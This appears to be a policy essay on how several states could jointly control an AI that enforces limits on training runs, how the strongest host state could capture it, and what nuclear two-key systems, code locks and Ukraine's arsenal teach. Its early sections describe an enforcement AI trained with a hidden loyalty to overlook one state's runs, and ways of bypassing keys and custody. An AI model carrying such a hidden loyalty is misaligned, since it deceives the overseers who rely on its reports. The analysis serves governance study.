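# Joint international control of an enforcement AI, and whether the strongest member state can capture it

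## What joint control of an enforcement AI means

An enforcement AI is an AI system, or a set of AI-governed chips, that detects or stops breaches of an international agreement. Several proposals for an agreement on advanced AI would place such a system under the joint command of a group of states, with votes, vetoes and split cryptographic keys to keep any one of them from misusing it. The states can divide votes and keys however they choose, but the computers have to be on some state's territory, and the obvious host is often the state that already has the most money, chips and soldiers.

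In a hypothetical case, five states, A to E, agree to ban AI training runs above a certain size. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and it often takes months and many thousands of chips. To police the ban, the states build an AI that looks for signs of large computations, such as power use and chip purchases, and can order the chips involved to stop. Each state has one vote and one key. The AI may stop a run only after four states have voted to stop it and four keys have signed the order. A is the strongest state and hosts the main data centre. The AI then flags a banned run in A.

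A can escape enforcement without forging a signature or miscounting a vote. If it loses the vote four to one and the other four sign the order, its grid operator can cut the power to the data centre and call it a fault. Its army can also enter the site, send the foreign staff home and give A's engineers as long as they need to remove the key check. Or A's contractors, who did most of the work on the AI two years earlier, may have trained it to overlook A's runs. The AI would then never flag those runs, and the other four would have nothing to vote on.

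Here, A is both the dominant member and the host state. The dominant member has the most power over the joint system, through money, technology, territory or arms, and the host state has the hardware on its territory. Capture means one member gains the power to use, redirect or disable the joint system against the agreed rules or without the agreed consent.

### Five layers of control

"Control" of the system in the example is really five things, and different parties can hold them.

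The council makes a decision by vote, under rules that set who sits on it, how many votes each member has, and how many votes it takes to pass an order. The system acts on the order only after authorization, in which keyholders sign the order and the system checks their signatures. Engineers can require several separate parties to sign (multi-party authorization), usually with a threshold scheme, in which any k of n keyholders can authorize an order together and fewer than k cannot.

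Custody is physical possession of the hardware, as distinct from legal ownership or the right to decide. All five states may own the data centre equally while its guards answer to A. Supply covers the replacement chips, electricity, repairs and software updates that the system needs from outside to keep running. The supplier need not be the host. If C makes the chips and B writes the updates, both have leverage over the system without entering the data centre.

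The fifth layer is what the AI learned to do. A trained model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from them everything the model will do. Whoever trained it may therefore have given it a hidden loyalty, a tendency to favour one party while appearing neutral.

The safeguards at each of these layers depend on the other layers being sound. If A has bought enough votes on the council, the keyholders will sign its orders in good faith. If A's intelligence service has stolen four keys, the votes no longer matter, because the system checks signatures and cannot independently check what the council decided. If A has custody of the system, it can attack the software or circuitry that checks the keys, or copy the model weights onto computers that have no key check. A tampered update gets past both votes and keys if the members approve it without finding the flaw.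 If the AI has a hidden loyalty, the evidence before the council can be wrong even when every vote and signature is in order. Strengthening one layer far beyond the others therefore does little good, since requiring five keys instead of four, for example, does nothing to protect the circuit breaker.

What an attacker gains also varies from layer to layer. Cutting the power only lets A stop the system. With custody, A can stop it at once but can use it only after a delay. This delay, called the time to bypass, is how long a party with custody but without authorization needs before it can use the system for its own purposes. Designers of nuclear weapons faced the same problem earlier and built in coded locks (permissive action links) partly to lengthen the time to bypass.

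### Four kinds of capture

The simplest kind of capture is using the system without the other members' consent. A's agencies use the detector on D's lawful data centres, to find out what D's companies are computing or to shut them down. To do this, A needs the keys or a way around them. A will also want to keep it secret, because the system is most useful to A while the other members still trust it and give it data.

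Blocking legitimate use is much easier. A only has to make the system fail, and systems often fail for innocent reasons. Blocking may also be all A needs if it wants to finish a banned training run. If the run takes three months, A can keep the system down that long by faking repairs, then switch it back on.

In a seizure and exit, A announces that it is leaving the agreement and keeps the building, the chips and the weights. The other members may know within the hour, so the outcome depends on whether A can get value from the machine before they can make A regret the seizure.

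Slow capture happens through staff, money and updates. Say A pays 60 percent of the budget, so the council hesitates to oppose it. A also has most of the good engineers, so its citizens write most of the updates, and after some years nobody from the other four states understands the system well enough to object to one. Each step may have passed a vote, but it is still capture because the other four never agreed to the combined result. Because it happens gradually, there is no obvious moment for them to protest.

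A defence against one threat can be useless against another, or even make it worse. Split keys make unauthorized use harder but don't protect against a power cut. A second data centre in state E would stop state A from blinding the system by itself, but it would also add a second host state and a second place where the weights could be stolen.

### Any one can stop it, or several must agree

Joint control can follow one of two rules that people easily confuse. Either the system runs by default and any single member can stop it, or it stays idle until several members agree that it should act.

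Under the second rule, k of the n members must approve an action. Any n − k + 1 of them can therefore block it by withholding approval, since that leaves only k − 1 to sign. The number needed to act and the number needed to block add up to n + 1, so requiring one more approval makes misuse harder but also means that one fewer member is needed to obstruct. With five states, any two can block an action if k = 4, and any one can if k = 5. If k = 2, two states could use the system against the other three, who could not prevent it because blocking would take four.

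If the dominant member, A, can count on c votes, including its own and those of states that depend on it, then k must be larger than c to keep A's group from acting alone, and n − k + 1 must be larger than c to keep it from blocking alone. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2c + 1. In the five-state example, k = 3 is the only threshold that works if A can count on one ally, and no threshold works if it can count on two. The same holds for shares when votes are weighted, where a blocking share is enough votes or keys to stop a decision alone. The members' formal independence therefore matters less than whether the weaker ones are able to refuse the strongest.

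If any one member can stop the system, the members risk paralysis and blackmail. A state can halt the AI just after it flags that state's training run, or C, which has no quarrel about AI, can threaten to halt it until the others lift a tariff. Paralysis helps whichever state is furthest along with a forbidden project, which may well be the dominant member. If several members must agree and none can stop the system alone, a majority can abuse its power. A, B, C and D could vote to disable E's lawful runs because E's companies have become too good, and E could do little except leave. The weakest member would probably ask for an individual stop because it fears a majority, and the strongest because it dislikes losing votes.

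A charter can mix the two. For instance, any one member might be able to pause the system for 72 hours, with the pause lapsing unless two others join it, and a state under investigation might have no right to pause its own case. That would reduce what a member could extort by threatening a pause. It would not constrain the host, which can stop the system whatever the charter provides. The other members' ability to stop it is less certain. If B orders a halt while A's soldiers hold the building, someone in A has to carry out the order. B is in a stronger position if it supplies something the machine cannot run without, such as a regular signature or a part, and can withhold it.

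### Six questions for any joint system

The same questions apply to a warhead, a stock of plutonium or a payment network as to a data centre:

1. Who decides, and how many votes does it take?
2. Who holds the keys, and how many keys are enough?
3. Who has custody of the machine?
4. What is the time to bypass?
5. How soon would the other members know?
6. What could they do about it?

Questions four to six need to be answered together. Let b be the time A needs to bypass the controls, d the time the others take to notice, and r the time they then need to respond. The others may be able to stop A from benefiting from a seizure only if d + r is less than b. If A needs 60 days to get around the key check, and the others notice after 10 days and need 30 more to cut off chip deliveries and start up a spare site, they have 20 days to spare. If A needs only a week, it finishes before the others notice.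 For blocking, b is zero, so the others can rely only on spare capacity elsewhere or a penalty that A cares about.

The figure for b may be too high, because A can practise for years on similar machines, or on a stolen copy of the software, before its troops arrive. The delay that matters starts with A's first visible move, and it may be far shorter than an engineer's honest estimate of the work. A also has good reason to let the others believe the delay is long.

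Noticing is not enough either, since A may not care. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a state will hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival is held back too. Wagman is a Harvard fellow and a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body on money laundering. Since perfect verification is impossible, she says the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that states do better by complying. She proposes a pact under which agreed warning signs, such as a sharp rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, trigger a slowdown or a pause. An enforcement AI is one way to detect cheating, but B to E then need the same confidence about what A does with the machine in its custody.

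### What exists at the end of 2026

No joint enforcement body for AI exists. In September 2026, officials from the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, held the first AI dialogue during trade talks, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a report from China's state news agency. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) beforehand quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who thought a formal agreement might be close to impossible and that the two presidents needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

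The American and Chinese governments used different terms for the technology. The White House said that the leaders had settled on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's text, quoted alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), uses "AI" throughout.

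US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel, which incidents would count, or what should follow an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

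The plan has no common vote, shared keys or joint machine. Of the six questions, it bears on the fifth, how soon the others would know, and it relies on the state with the problem to report it. Both governments may want to report an accident, but a state would not want to report a seizure while carrying it out.

The November round is harder to trace. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions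 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not mention the incident channel or a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether that session took place and whether the channel works.

The United States is already acting alone to control the supply of advanced AI chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to them. AsiaOne reported that the tighter restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

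## Code locks on nuclear weapons in NATO and Ukraine

In September 1954 the United States began moving nuclear warheads to Europe for use by NATO, its military alliance with Canada and Western European states. It owned the warheads and meant to decide when anyone used them, but it kept them on other countries' bases, and in a war allied crews would have fired many of them. The United States therefore needed a way to keep a host from using a weapon without permission. In the five-state example, A is both the host and the strongest member, but in NATO the strongest member kept its weapons in weaker members' countries.

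### Two keys for the Thor missiles

Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles from 1959 to 1963. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, and American officers kept control of the warheads. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) draws on archives and officers' memories to describe how the two governments shared control of a launch. An agreement of February 1958 made any launch a joint decision. Each government would have sent its order down its own chain of command to the squadron, where a British and an American officer each had a physical key. The British key started the launch sequence, and the American key armed the warhead. In threshold-scheme terms, a nuclear launch required both of two shares (k = n = 2), so either government could block it.

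The first plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles, which would have given the United States much firmer custody but made the missiles slow to prepare. Getting them ready would have taken 57 hours with the warheads at Lakenheath, an air base in eastern England, and 24 hours with the warheads at the main missile bases, compared with 15 minutes with the warheads already fitted. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the two governments decided to fit the warheads permanently. The US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, had been bluntly warned that if America's only real control was one of two firing keys, the ally with the other key could equally claim exclusive custody.

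The keys were not very reliable at first. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the US Air Force and the manufacturer had to correct the fault in every missile. Another launch officer told Twigge and Scott that working out ways round the two-key system was "a game we all played", apparently to improve it.

Formally, each side held one of the two keys, but the British veto was firmer than the American one because only one American serviceman took part in a launch, among a British crew. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that the British could have armed the missiles without him, and virtually inconceivable that he could have launched one without them. Because the British had more people present, they would have needed much less time to bypass the other side's control.

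### What Congress found in Europe

In continental Europe, American control of nuclear weapons could depend on a single custodian. Under the arrangement that NATO adopted in December 1957, the warheads had to stay apart from their missiles and aircraft until the United States released them. According to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023), at least one American custodian had to be with the weapons at all times, while the host country provided the security around them.

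Late in 1960, members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases and found that in many cases the controls existed more in theory than in practice, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Some allies could have launched weapons on their own, especially the bombs aboard "quick reaction alert" aircraft waiting on the runway. They also found that the Defense Department had made some of its agreements with allies outside the recognised legal channels and without telling Congress.

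Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, discussed these findings in a closed session with General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to become NATO's supreme commander in Europe. According to the transcript (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962), Holifield said that the Americans had only "token custody" of some weapons and had in practice turned them over to friendly nations. He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about a seizure or a colonels' revolt. At one base, the staff relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. The law required the United States to keep possession of its warheads, and most of Congress believed that it did, but Holifield thought this had become a fiction.

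Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic lock with the master control in American hands. The American weapons laboratories began work on one soon after the tour.

### Kennedy's order

In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962), President Kennedy ordered such locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. A week earlier, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a review that listed four possible aims for a lock, in order of increasing difficulty: stopping a single deranged person, satisfying the legal and political requirements of American control, keeping American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle, and making a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had taken it by force.

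Wiesner thought that existing safeguards already met the first aim at least partly. Meeting the fourth would take further development, because it required a weapon that would destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He still expected the available hardware to deter unauthorized use by the troops holding the weapons. Kennedy therefore bought the locks knowing that a foreign government with engineers and time might soon defeat them.

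Wiesner offered five programmes for installing code locks. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which also covered weapons held by American forces and was expected to be complete in August 1964. Holifield's committee thought this went too far, because it wanted locks on weapons stationed among foreign troops but saw no need for them on American ships. Lemnitzer agreed that the locks were useful in some ways, but feared that American forces might be unable to use their own weapons in wartime if the enemy destroyed a headquarters or cut communications.

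Wiesner's memo had already dealt with that objection. Any level of command could hold the code, and in an emergency a headquarters could release it to the American custodian at the base. That would restore the old readiness but also the old weakness, because a lock protects against much less when its code is at the base than when it is in Washington. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

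### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into the weapon. Without the right code, the crew can load and drop the bomb but cannot arm it. The early plan was to fit aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles with an electromechanical switch that needed a preset number. Some bombs that engineers could not easily refit got a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work.

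Later generations of the locks had longer codes and limited the number of guesses. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, lists types from a four-digit switch to a twelve-digit one that accepts several codes. A thief who can try one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. Six digits would take him up to 116 days, and twelve up to about 300,000 years. Limiting the guesses helps even more. If a six-digit lock shuts after ten wrong codes, his chance of opening it is one in 100,000, no matter how long he has.

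He can also ignore the code and attack the lock, so the lock's position matters. A padlock on the bomb's casing would delay him only as long as it took to cut. Wiesner recommended building the lock into the electronic package of future weapons, so that removing the lock would mean taking the package apart. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing the lock to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the most modern PALs also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

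Each of these features lengthens the time to bypass. A thief who disables the weapon while trying to bypass the lock still has the plutonium or uranium and many of the parts, but he has to rebuild the weapon before he can use it. A state with its own weapons programme could rebuild it much sooner than a state without one. The time to bypass a given lock therefore depends on the attacker, and published estimates are meaningful only if they specify the attacker.

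A good lock can also fail if people handle its code carelessly. Kristensen and colleagues recount that Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command and former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for some 15 years and that this was an open secret. His story concerned missiles in silos on American soil, so we can infer little from it about the bombs in Europe. It does suggest that soldiers who fear being unable to fire will weaken a lock themselves if nobody checks.

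### A lock for the owner

Bellovin lists terrorists, enemy countries and rogue American troops among the parties that a PAL should stop, and names America's allies as the original motivation. To guard against an ally, the lock only has to keep the host country from arming the weapon. An American president can still send the code to an American crew even if the host objects. The host has no code of its own to withhold, whereas the British officer at a Thor site could at least refuse to turn his key.

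Engineers could have given the host a share of control, for example with a lock that opens only when two governments each enter half of a code. The United States did not want one. According to Kristensen and colleagues, its position in the early Cold War was that no president would accept an allied veto over American nuclear use. A split code would not have constrained the United States much anyway. American laboratories designed the lock and American technicians serviced it, so they could have changed it during routine maintenance. The United States also had thousands of other weapons on its own territory that needed no other country's code.

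### A fleet that everyone would own

The Multilateral Force was the one serious prospect in these years for allies that wanted more than a promise of consultation. The Eisenhower administration proposed it in December 1960, initially with submarines. The Kennedy administration changed the plan to 25 surface ships with eight Polaris missiles each. The participating states would jointly own the ships and missiles, share the costs, and crew each ship with sailors from several countries.

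This addressed the custody problem more directly than the PAL did. A ship at sea is on nobody's territory, and if no nationality makes up most of the crew, none can easily take the ship over. Crew members from several other navies would see any attempt and could report it by radio. But the ships would still have needed ports, spare parts and warhead maintenance, and the United States would have provided the maintenance.

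The governments never settled who could order the missiles to fire. One formula was unanimity, which would have given every participant a veto. Another was a majority vote that had to include the United States, which would have left only the strongest member with a veto. There was also talk of a "European clause", under which the participants could reconsider the American veto if Western Europe one day formed a political union. West Germany, which expected to pay much of the cost, was especially interested in that possibility.

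The US Navy tested the mixed crew in 1964 and 1965, when the destroyer *Claude V. Ricketts* sailed with officers and men from seven NATO countries. The navy considered the trial a success. Sailors from different countries could evidently run a warship together, but the trial could not show what they would do if their governments gave them conflicting orders, which is the situation the mixed crew was meant to handle.

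By then the plan was in trouble. France refused to take part. Britain's new Labour government put forward a rival scheme in late 1964, which left West Germany as the only large ally still keen. The Soviet Union objected to any German share in nuclear weapons, and many in Congress disliked sharing them with anyone. In December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to join, and the project faded during 1965. The American veto had made it hard to win support from the start, because the allies would be paying for missiles they still couldn't fire without American consent. But if the United States gave up the veto, other governments could take the country into a nuclear war.

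During the negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars the spread of nuclear weapons to further states, the United States sought to reassure the Soviet Union by promising never to give up its veto over the launch of its own weapons. Kristensen and colleagues report that Soviet negotiators said in 1966 that they had no objection to NATO consultation and planning. The two governments then wrote the treaty's first two articles together so that NATO's existing nuclear arrangements could continue. Here, a rival outside the alliance preferred that its dominant member keep sole control.

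### The bombs in Europe today

The number of US nuclear weapons in Europe peaked in 1971 at more than 7,000. In 2023 Kristensen and colleagues estimated that about 100 remained, all B61 aircraft bombs, at six bases in five countries. The US Air Force keeps them in vaults under the aircraft shelters, and its own squadrons guard and maintain them.

| Base | Host state | Estimated bombs | Whose aircraft would carry them |
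|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian |
| Büchel | Germany | 10–15 | German |
| Ghedi | Italy | 10–15 | Italian |
| Aviano | Italy | 20–30 | American |
| Volkel | Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch |
| Incirlik | Turkey | 20–30 | American, flown in for the purpose |

None of the five hosts can use a bomb unless the United States releases it, but it is less clear whether any of them can stop the United States from using one. Majnemer's *A Nuclear Veto* examines this question separately for the whole alliance and for individual hosts, in each case comparing the written commitments with what a government could do in practice.

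On paper, the allies have quite a lot of say over the use of nuclear weapons. According to a 2022 NATO factsheet, any nuclear mission requires explicit approval by the Nuclear Planning Group, where every member except France has a seat, and authorization by the American president and the British prime minister. Earlier promises were weaker. In 1962 the United States promised to consult its allies if time permitted, and NATO later agreed to give "special weight" to the views of countries directly involved, such as those with the weapons on their soil.

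Some host countries negotiated their own terms. Majnemer quotes a 1962 Italian agreement under which both governments must agree before anyone uses the American weapons in Italy. Canada, which hosted American warheads until 1984, had an agreement requiring both governments to authorize their use, with prior consultation "where practical". A later exchange of notes listed emergencies, such as a Soviet attack on the continent, in which the joint North American air defence commander could act without Canada's authorization. These emergencies covered roughly the circumstances in which anyone would have wanted to use the weapons. West Germany obtained only a limited right to consultation, in 1968.

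In practice, an ally's say depends mostly on who flies the aircraft. Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands can order their pilots not to fly. Italy can do the same at Ghedi but not at Aviano, where the pilots are American. The United States could also withhold the bombs from a reluctant host and send in its own aircraft or fly the bombs out. The host could then close its airspace or block the runway, but Majnemer doubts that a host would be willing or able to do this against the United States. Allies that host no bombs have even less to withhold. Several have agreed to support a nuclear mission with refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences, but American forces can do all of that themselves.

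Turkey has the most leverage because it does not let the United States base the aircraft needed to deliver the bombs at Incirlik. An American crew would have to fly in first, which takes time and is hard to hide. This restriction on what the dominant member may bring into the country has given Turkey more control than Canada got from a clause about joint authorization. The United States also worries about custody, and the Pentagon has reportedly reviewed plans to remove the bombs from Turkey for security reasons, despite the locks.

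Majnemer sees a trade-off between joint control and deterrence that NATO has never resolved. The bombs deter an enemy only if he believes someone would use them, and he will believe it less if 30 governments have to agree first. The Cold War allies accepted ambiguous wording, and she expects the disagreement to grow sharper as European trust in the United States declines. An enforcement AI has a similar difficulty whenever it must act quickly, because a state considering a forbidden training run will ask whether the council could agree in time to stop it.

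In a more extreme case, Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, has claimed a personal veto over the Russian nuclear weapons that both governments say are in Belarus. Kristensen and colleagues could not tell how much influence Belarus has, but they consider it extremely unlikely that Russia would let Belarus launch the weapons independently.

### Ukraine had the warheads and Russia had the codes

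When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine hosted the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, count 130 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each and 46 SS-24 missiles with ten each, or 1,240 warheads. There were also 44 long-range bombers with 1,068 nuclear cruise missiles, and 2,883 shorter-range tactical weapons. Other counts are somewhat lower.

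The successor states Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan formally agreed that their leaders would decide jointly on any use of the weapons, over a special telephone line. But launch authority stayed with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the joint forces, Marshal Shaposhnikov. Yeltsin reportedly signed a secret decree that allowed him to order a strike in an emergency without consulting the other leaders. If so, he could bypass the joint decision without defeating any technical safeguard, because the system had never required the other three leaders to take part.

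Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked for a "blocking button" to prevent Russia from starting a nuclear war from Ukrainian soil. In April 1992 the head of Khartron, a Ukrainian company that built missile guidance systems, told him that nobody could add one to the command system without Russia's consent. Kravchuk settled for a spoken code, which he shared with General Mikhtyuk, the commander of the missile army in Ukraine. The general was not to carry out a launch order from Moscow without the code.

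*The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), an exchange about a book by Mariana Budjeryn, discusses how much this was worth. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat in the negotiations, recalled that Ukrainian officials were confident no missile would be launched without Kravchuk's order. Budjeryn replied that the two accounts agree. The spoken code was that order, and it worked only as long as Mikhtyuk was loyal to Kravchuk. A host can wreck a missile at any time, but Kravchuk wanted to keep the missiles working and be able to refuse an individual launch, which required help from whoever ran the command system.

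Ukraine took physical control of the weapons in steps. It placed the military units on its territory under its own authority and had soldiers swear loyalty to Ukraine. In April 1992 Kravchuk claimed "administrative" control over the strategic forces, which covered everything except launch orders. The central warhead stores, which had always been under Moscow's command, became part of the Ukrainian armed forces the same year. Budjeryn wrote in her book that Russia kept those stores, but Pifer corrected her. Retired Russian officers had told him that Ukrainians alone had custody of the warheads, and that Moscow trusted them because the officers on both sides knew each other from Soviet service.

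Russia was more anxious about the tactical weapons, because they were small and easy to move and some may have had no code locks. The Russian general who ran the warhead directorate from 1992 said that Russia's forces did not have PALs on everything until 1993. When Kravchuk suspended the transfers to Russia in February 1992, Russian officials threatened that the remaining weapons might be destroyed where they were. The transfers soon resumed, and by May the tactical weapons had left Ukraine. Sinovets adds, in the exchange with Pifer and colleagues, that the Ukrainian defence ministry was then so much under Russian influence that it could restart the shipments without the consent of Ukraine's civilian leaders. On this account, the officers in charge of the trains followed Moscow even though the president may have had legal custody of the weapons.

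### How long Ukraine would have needed

Analysts in 1993 thought Ukraine would need 6 to 18 months to gain operational control of the strategic weapons, according to Sinovets and Budjeryn. Senior Russian officers told Time that Ukraine was doing everything it could to break the codes and would succeed in six months to a year, but they had a motive to exaggerate. Reports that Ukraine was tampering with the command system also circulated that year, and Sinovets and Budjeryn find it difficult to tell whether they were true or part of a Russian effort to alarm the West and pressure Kyiv.

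The estimates depend on the weapon. Bruce Blair thought the simplest route was to build new guidance and blocking devices for the SS-24, a missile that Ukraine manufactured itself. But the SS-24 could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres, which ruled out targets in the European part of Russia. The SS-19 could have reached Moscow, but its service life was due to end in 1998 and its fuel was highly toxic. The bombers had the weakest protection. Their cruise missiles had PALs, which Blair dismissed as "gimmicks designed to buy time". Every PAL is meant to delay unauthorised use, so he evidently meant that these would delay it very little. A usable estimate of b, the time to bypass, therefore has to cover everything from breaking the lock to having a weapon that can do what the thief wants.

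Maintaining the weapons would have been harder than unlocking them. Ukraine mined uranium but could not enrich it, and it had no warhead plant. It depended on Russia for warhead maintenance, although Russia depended on a Ukrainian factory to service some of its own largest missiles. Time reported that by 1993 Ukraine no longer let Russian engineers do routine maintenance on the missiles. The Russians feared that the missiles were deteriorating, and Kravchuk himself warned that they could become more dangerous than Chernobyl.

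In 1993, when Ukraine's economy was shrinking fast, a Ukrainian feasibility study estimated that a guidance system, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost $3 billion. The foreign ministry estimated that once the warheads expired, in 5 to 10 years, reprocessing their material would cost another $400 million to $500 million a year.

### Did Ukraine ever have a deterrent?

Many writers hold that Ukraine gave up nothing it could have used. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, quotes the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history as saying that no one denied that the authority to launch remained in Moscow. It adds that even with the codes, Ukraine could not have maintained the weapons safely. Robin Möser argues in the exchange with Pifer and colleagues that Ukraine never had operational control and never tried to get it.

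Sinovets and Budjeryn think that this understates what Ukraine could do. It had missile designers, a maker of command hardware and more nuclear expertise than some poor countries that built a bomb. In their view, the real question was how long gaining control would have taken and what it would have cost. They attribute Ukraine's restraint to its politics. Its leaders hardly thought of the weapons as a deterrent, except for one former missile commander, who wanted to operate them jointly with Russia against the West. Yuriy Kostenko, who led the parliament's pro-nuclear group, wanted to keep some missiles for a while as protection and as a bargaining chip.

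Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different dates. Ukraine could not have fired a missile at Russia in January 1992. If it had started work that spring, it could plausibly have had a few usable weapons by the end of 1993, but with serious damage to its diplomatic relations, and most of the weapons would have been near the end of their service lives ten years later. Both sides could accept these points. The evidence on intentions is weaker, since it relies heavily on interviews given decades later by people who knew the outcome, and on files that remain partly closed.

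Ukraine gave up the weapons because of a bargain it made with Russia and the United States in January 1994. Ukraine would send the strategic warheads to Russia and receive reactor fuel in return for the uranium in them. The United States would pay for dismantling the missiles and silos. Ukraine would also get security assurances, which the Budapest Memorandum set out that December. If Ukraine had refused, it would probably have faced isolation and sanctions, and Russia supplied the fuel for power stations that produced about 30 percent of Ukraine's energy. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. Russia broke the assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched its full invasion in 2022.

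Kravchuk claimed administrative control 21 months before the agreement of January 1994, which is longer than even the highest estimate of the time needed to bypass the locks. If Ukraine had been determined to bypass them from the start, the codes alone would not have stopped it before the negotiations ended, though the other parties might well have moved faster against an open attempt. Ukraine's restraint seems to have come more from its dependence on Russia and the West, and from its leaders' own preferences, than from the difficulty of bypassing the locks.

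### From warheads to weights

Some of this applies directly to an enforcement AI. A lock built into the working parts protects better than one on the door, which is the idea behind tamper protection on AI chips. The members should ask who can change the lock unnoticed during maintenance. They should also worry, as Lemnitzer did, that the system will stop working if the link to headquarters fails, particularly if the host can cut that link.

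A PAL that disables the weapon after wrong codes suited the United States, which preferred a disabled bomb to a stolen one. The same feature is risky for an enforcement AI, because if A only wants to block the system, it can disable it by entering wrong codes on purpose. The designers would have to choose between a lock that is hard to defeat and one that is hard to abuse, or keep a spare system beyond A's reach.

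A dominant member that hosts an enforcement AI would also be much less constrained by dependence on others than Ukraine was. Ukraine was poor, newly independent and reliant on Russia for fuel. The dominant member may well generate its own electricity and design its own chips, and the other members may need its market more than it needs theirs.

But the greatest difference is that model weights can be copied. Someone who steals a warhead has to defeat another lock to use a second one, and defeating each lock takes skilled labour and can fail. Once A has a readable copy of the weights, it can run the model on as many machines as it has suitable chips for. A limit on guesses does not protect the weights, because A can copy the encrypted file and attack the copies without touching the original. Good encryption has far too many possible keys for guessing to work anyway, so A would look for the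 moment when the system decrypts the weights to run them. A working AI does this every day, while a nuclear weapon can stay locked for its entire life.

Weights also do not decay, although the model may become outdated and the chips wear out. Ukraine's warheads would have expired within about ten years, so waiting favoured the states that could make new ones. Inspectors can also check a handover of warheads. Russia could count them as they came off the trains, and when the last one arrived in June 1996, Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. If A seizes an enforcement AI and later returns its servers, the other members can count the servers, but they have no comparable way to find out whether A kept a copy of the weights.

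## Euratom and common ownership of nuclear material

The Multilateral Force was a modest version of an idea that American officials had put forward in March 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own and run every plant that could make material for bombs. States and companies would keep the less dangerous work, such as research with small amounts of material. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee behind the report, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led the committee's board of advisers. The board thought it unrealistic to rely on a treaty that only outlawed atomic weapons, and did not expect inspection to make such a treaty safe enough.

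### Where to put the dangerous plants

Each of the Authority's plants would still have to be in some country. Lilienthal's board did not expect to defend them, because a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the host's army. Instead, the charter would spread plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could take over similar plants on theirs. A host could choose where within its borders a plant went and could have the electricity it generated, but which countries got plants would depend on security.

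The board also wanted a state to gain little immediate benefit from seizing a plant. The Authority would keep its stocks small and, where practical, diluted or altered so that nobody could use them in a bomb without further processing. The board estimated that, under those conditions, a state that seized a plant would need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war, and everyone would know about the seizure at once. In the earlier formula, b is at least a year and d is close to zero, so the other states have most of a year to respond.

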